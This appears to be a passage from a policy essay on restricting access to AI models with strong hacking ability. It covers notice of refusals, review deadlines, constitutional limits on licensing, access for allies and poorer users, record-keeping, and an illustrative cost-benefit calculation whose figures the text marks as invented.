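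Users can challenge a refusal only if they know about it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told users when a weaker model had answered their question, unless it suspected them of distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. According to the Stimson Center, AI researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and began telling those users too.

For a hosted model, a rule could require the provider to tell refused applicants what evidence was missing. This explanation need not describe how the provider detects misuse, so it would give attackers little help. The rule could also require a different person to review the case by a deadline, and an outside body could hear cases that remained in dispute.

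Rule-makers must also decide what happens when a review deadline passes without a decision. US federal law lets a gun sale proceed if the background check is unfinished after three business days, and the Charleston church murderer bought a pistol that way. De Mooy wants the same default for government reviews of new AI models, partly to stop officials from blocking a release by doing nothing. The risk is tolerable for a hosted model because the provider can tighten access later, but one missed deadline could put a dangerous open-weight model permanently in circulation. It would be safer to allow one short extension and then require the government to go to court to delay the release further.

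The US Constitution may also require some of these protections. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for model releases if Congress authorises it and its procedures are fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required licensing officials to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary federal rule-making may be too slow for AI, so Congress might have to put these deadlines in the statute.

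### Allies and poorer users

Rules written mainly to prevent diversion helped keep morphine from patients in poor countries. Access to restricted AI models was also very unequal at first. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the named partners in Project Glasswing were mainly US technology companies and banks. The UK's AI Security Institute also got access, and Anthropic later offered it to the EU, but most other governments and central banks had none.

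Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the choice the June export order left other countries. They can build on American models that they might lose at any time, or on domestic and open models, largely Chinese, that are less capable and have their own risks. Chatham House advises middle powers to negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies need these countries' trust and business.

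Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the US government negotiate agreements with AI companies that guarantee access to current and future models for priority agencies and critical infrastructure. Allies could seek similar agreements that also require companies to give notice before withdrawing access. But a company could not promise to ignore an export order, so allies would also need a commitment from the US government.

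Poorer users need help using a restricted model as well as permission to use it. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. Ee and Kraprayoon add in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to use a new model safely. They want governments to pay for finished defensive tools and send engineers to install them. One US programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

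Wider access gives thieves more accounts to target. Selling a model's results, as Anthropic does with its code-scanning product, reduces that risk because the customer never controls the model. Open weights appeal to poorer users because they are often cheap and nobody can withdraw them, but attackers get them at the same time.

### Records for judging the rule

Poor record-keeping stopped the GAO from assessing the lapsed US programme for chemical plants. Two of the AI proposals try to prevent this problem by requiring regular reports. De Mooy wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials repeatedly failed to report, their authority would lapse or Congress would have to renew it. The Frontier Act would send Congress every emergency order and a report twice a year. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill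 for omitting the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. Those protections would have made it safer for employees to reveal that a company's records were false.

These reports would mainly describe what the government did. To judge whether restricting a hosted model was worthwhile, researchers would also need:

- the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals of access, with waiting times, for each type of applicant
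- the share of blocked requests that a human reviewer later considered harmless
- the amount of misuse by vetted and unvetted users
- the date on which an open-weight model first passed the same tests
- the number of flaws that defenders repaired with the model, and how quickly users installed the fixes

If a company has more qualified applicants than it can process, it could admit them in random order. Researchers could then compare break-ins and repairs at organisations that got access early with those at similar organisations still waiting. This comparison would be much more convincing evidence of the benefit to defenders than a list of flaws found, though it would not show how many attackers the restriction stopped.

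Nobody can keep a complete record of how people use open weights. Regulators would have to rely on pre-release tests and on reports from victims of attacks, who often do not know which model the attacker used.

### A worked example of a temporary restriction

Suppose a company develops a model that is very good at hacking. It limits the model to vetted defenders until open-weight models match it, which takes m months. The restriction averts harm worth h a month, after allowing for displacement. It costs c a month in compliance and lost lawful use, and K to set up. It is worthwhile if

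**m(h − c) > K**

Suppose a restriction prevents $60 million of harm a month, imposes costs of $40 million a month, and takes $120 million to set up. The net benefit is $20 million a month, so recovering the set-up cost takes six months. Suppose defenders also use the delay to repair flaws, and each month of repairs prevents another $25 million of harm that would have occurred after the restriction ended.

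| | m = 3 months | m = 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted during the restriction | $180m | $720m |
| Monthly costs | −$120m | −$480m |
| Set-up cost | −$120m | −$120m |
| **Net benefit without repairs** | **−$60m** | **+$120m** |
| Benefit of repairs | $75m | $300m |
| **Net benefit with repairs** | **+$15m** | **+$420m** |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

Repairs make even the three-month restriction worthwhile. A repair counts only if defenders would not have made it otherwise and users install it. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that AI currently speeds up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair. Defenders may also fix the most dangerous flaws first, so much of the benefit may come early. If all of it came in the first three months, the net benefit over twelve months would be $195 million instead of $420 million.

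The company also has to end the restriction on time. Once open-weight models match the restricted one, h falls towards zero but c does not. Without repairs, extending the twelve-month restriction by three months would cancel its gain.

The set-up cost matters less for later models because the company can reuse its vetting system. A short restriction is then worthwhile whenever h exceeds c. But a system that makes restrictions easy to impose also makes it tempting to restrict models without good reason, which is part of the Stimson Center's worry about precedent.

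Some critics would not restrict access. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that finding and fixing flaws is more effective than tiered access. The two can work together, since delaying access gives defenders time to fix flaws. Dropping the restriction would also free less money for repairs than it might seem, because much of its cost, c, is the value of lawful work it prevents, which cannot be spent on security.

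Researchers have measured only one quantity in the example, m, and only for past models. Most tests of hacking ability show a recent gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, close to the six-month break-even point in the example without repairs. Forecasts vary more. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments predict China will match the strongest American hacking models in slightly less than a year, if it has not already done so.

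Nobody seems to have published an estimate of h, the harm that a restriction on an AI model averts each month. The evidence on c is mostly anecdotal. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI companies earn much of a model's profit in its first few months, so each week of delay is expensive for them. This leaves out the larger question of what their customers lose. AI companies presumably know much of K but have not disclosed it. Anthropic has published how many serious flaws its models helped to find, but that count does not show how much harm repairing them prevented.
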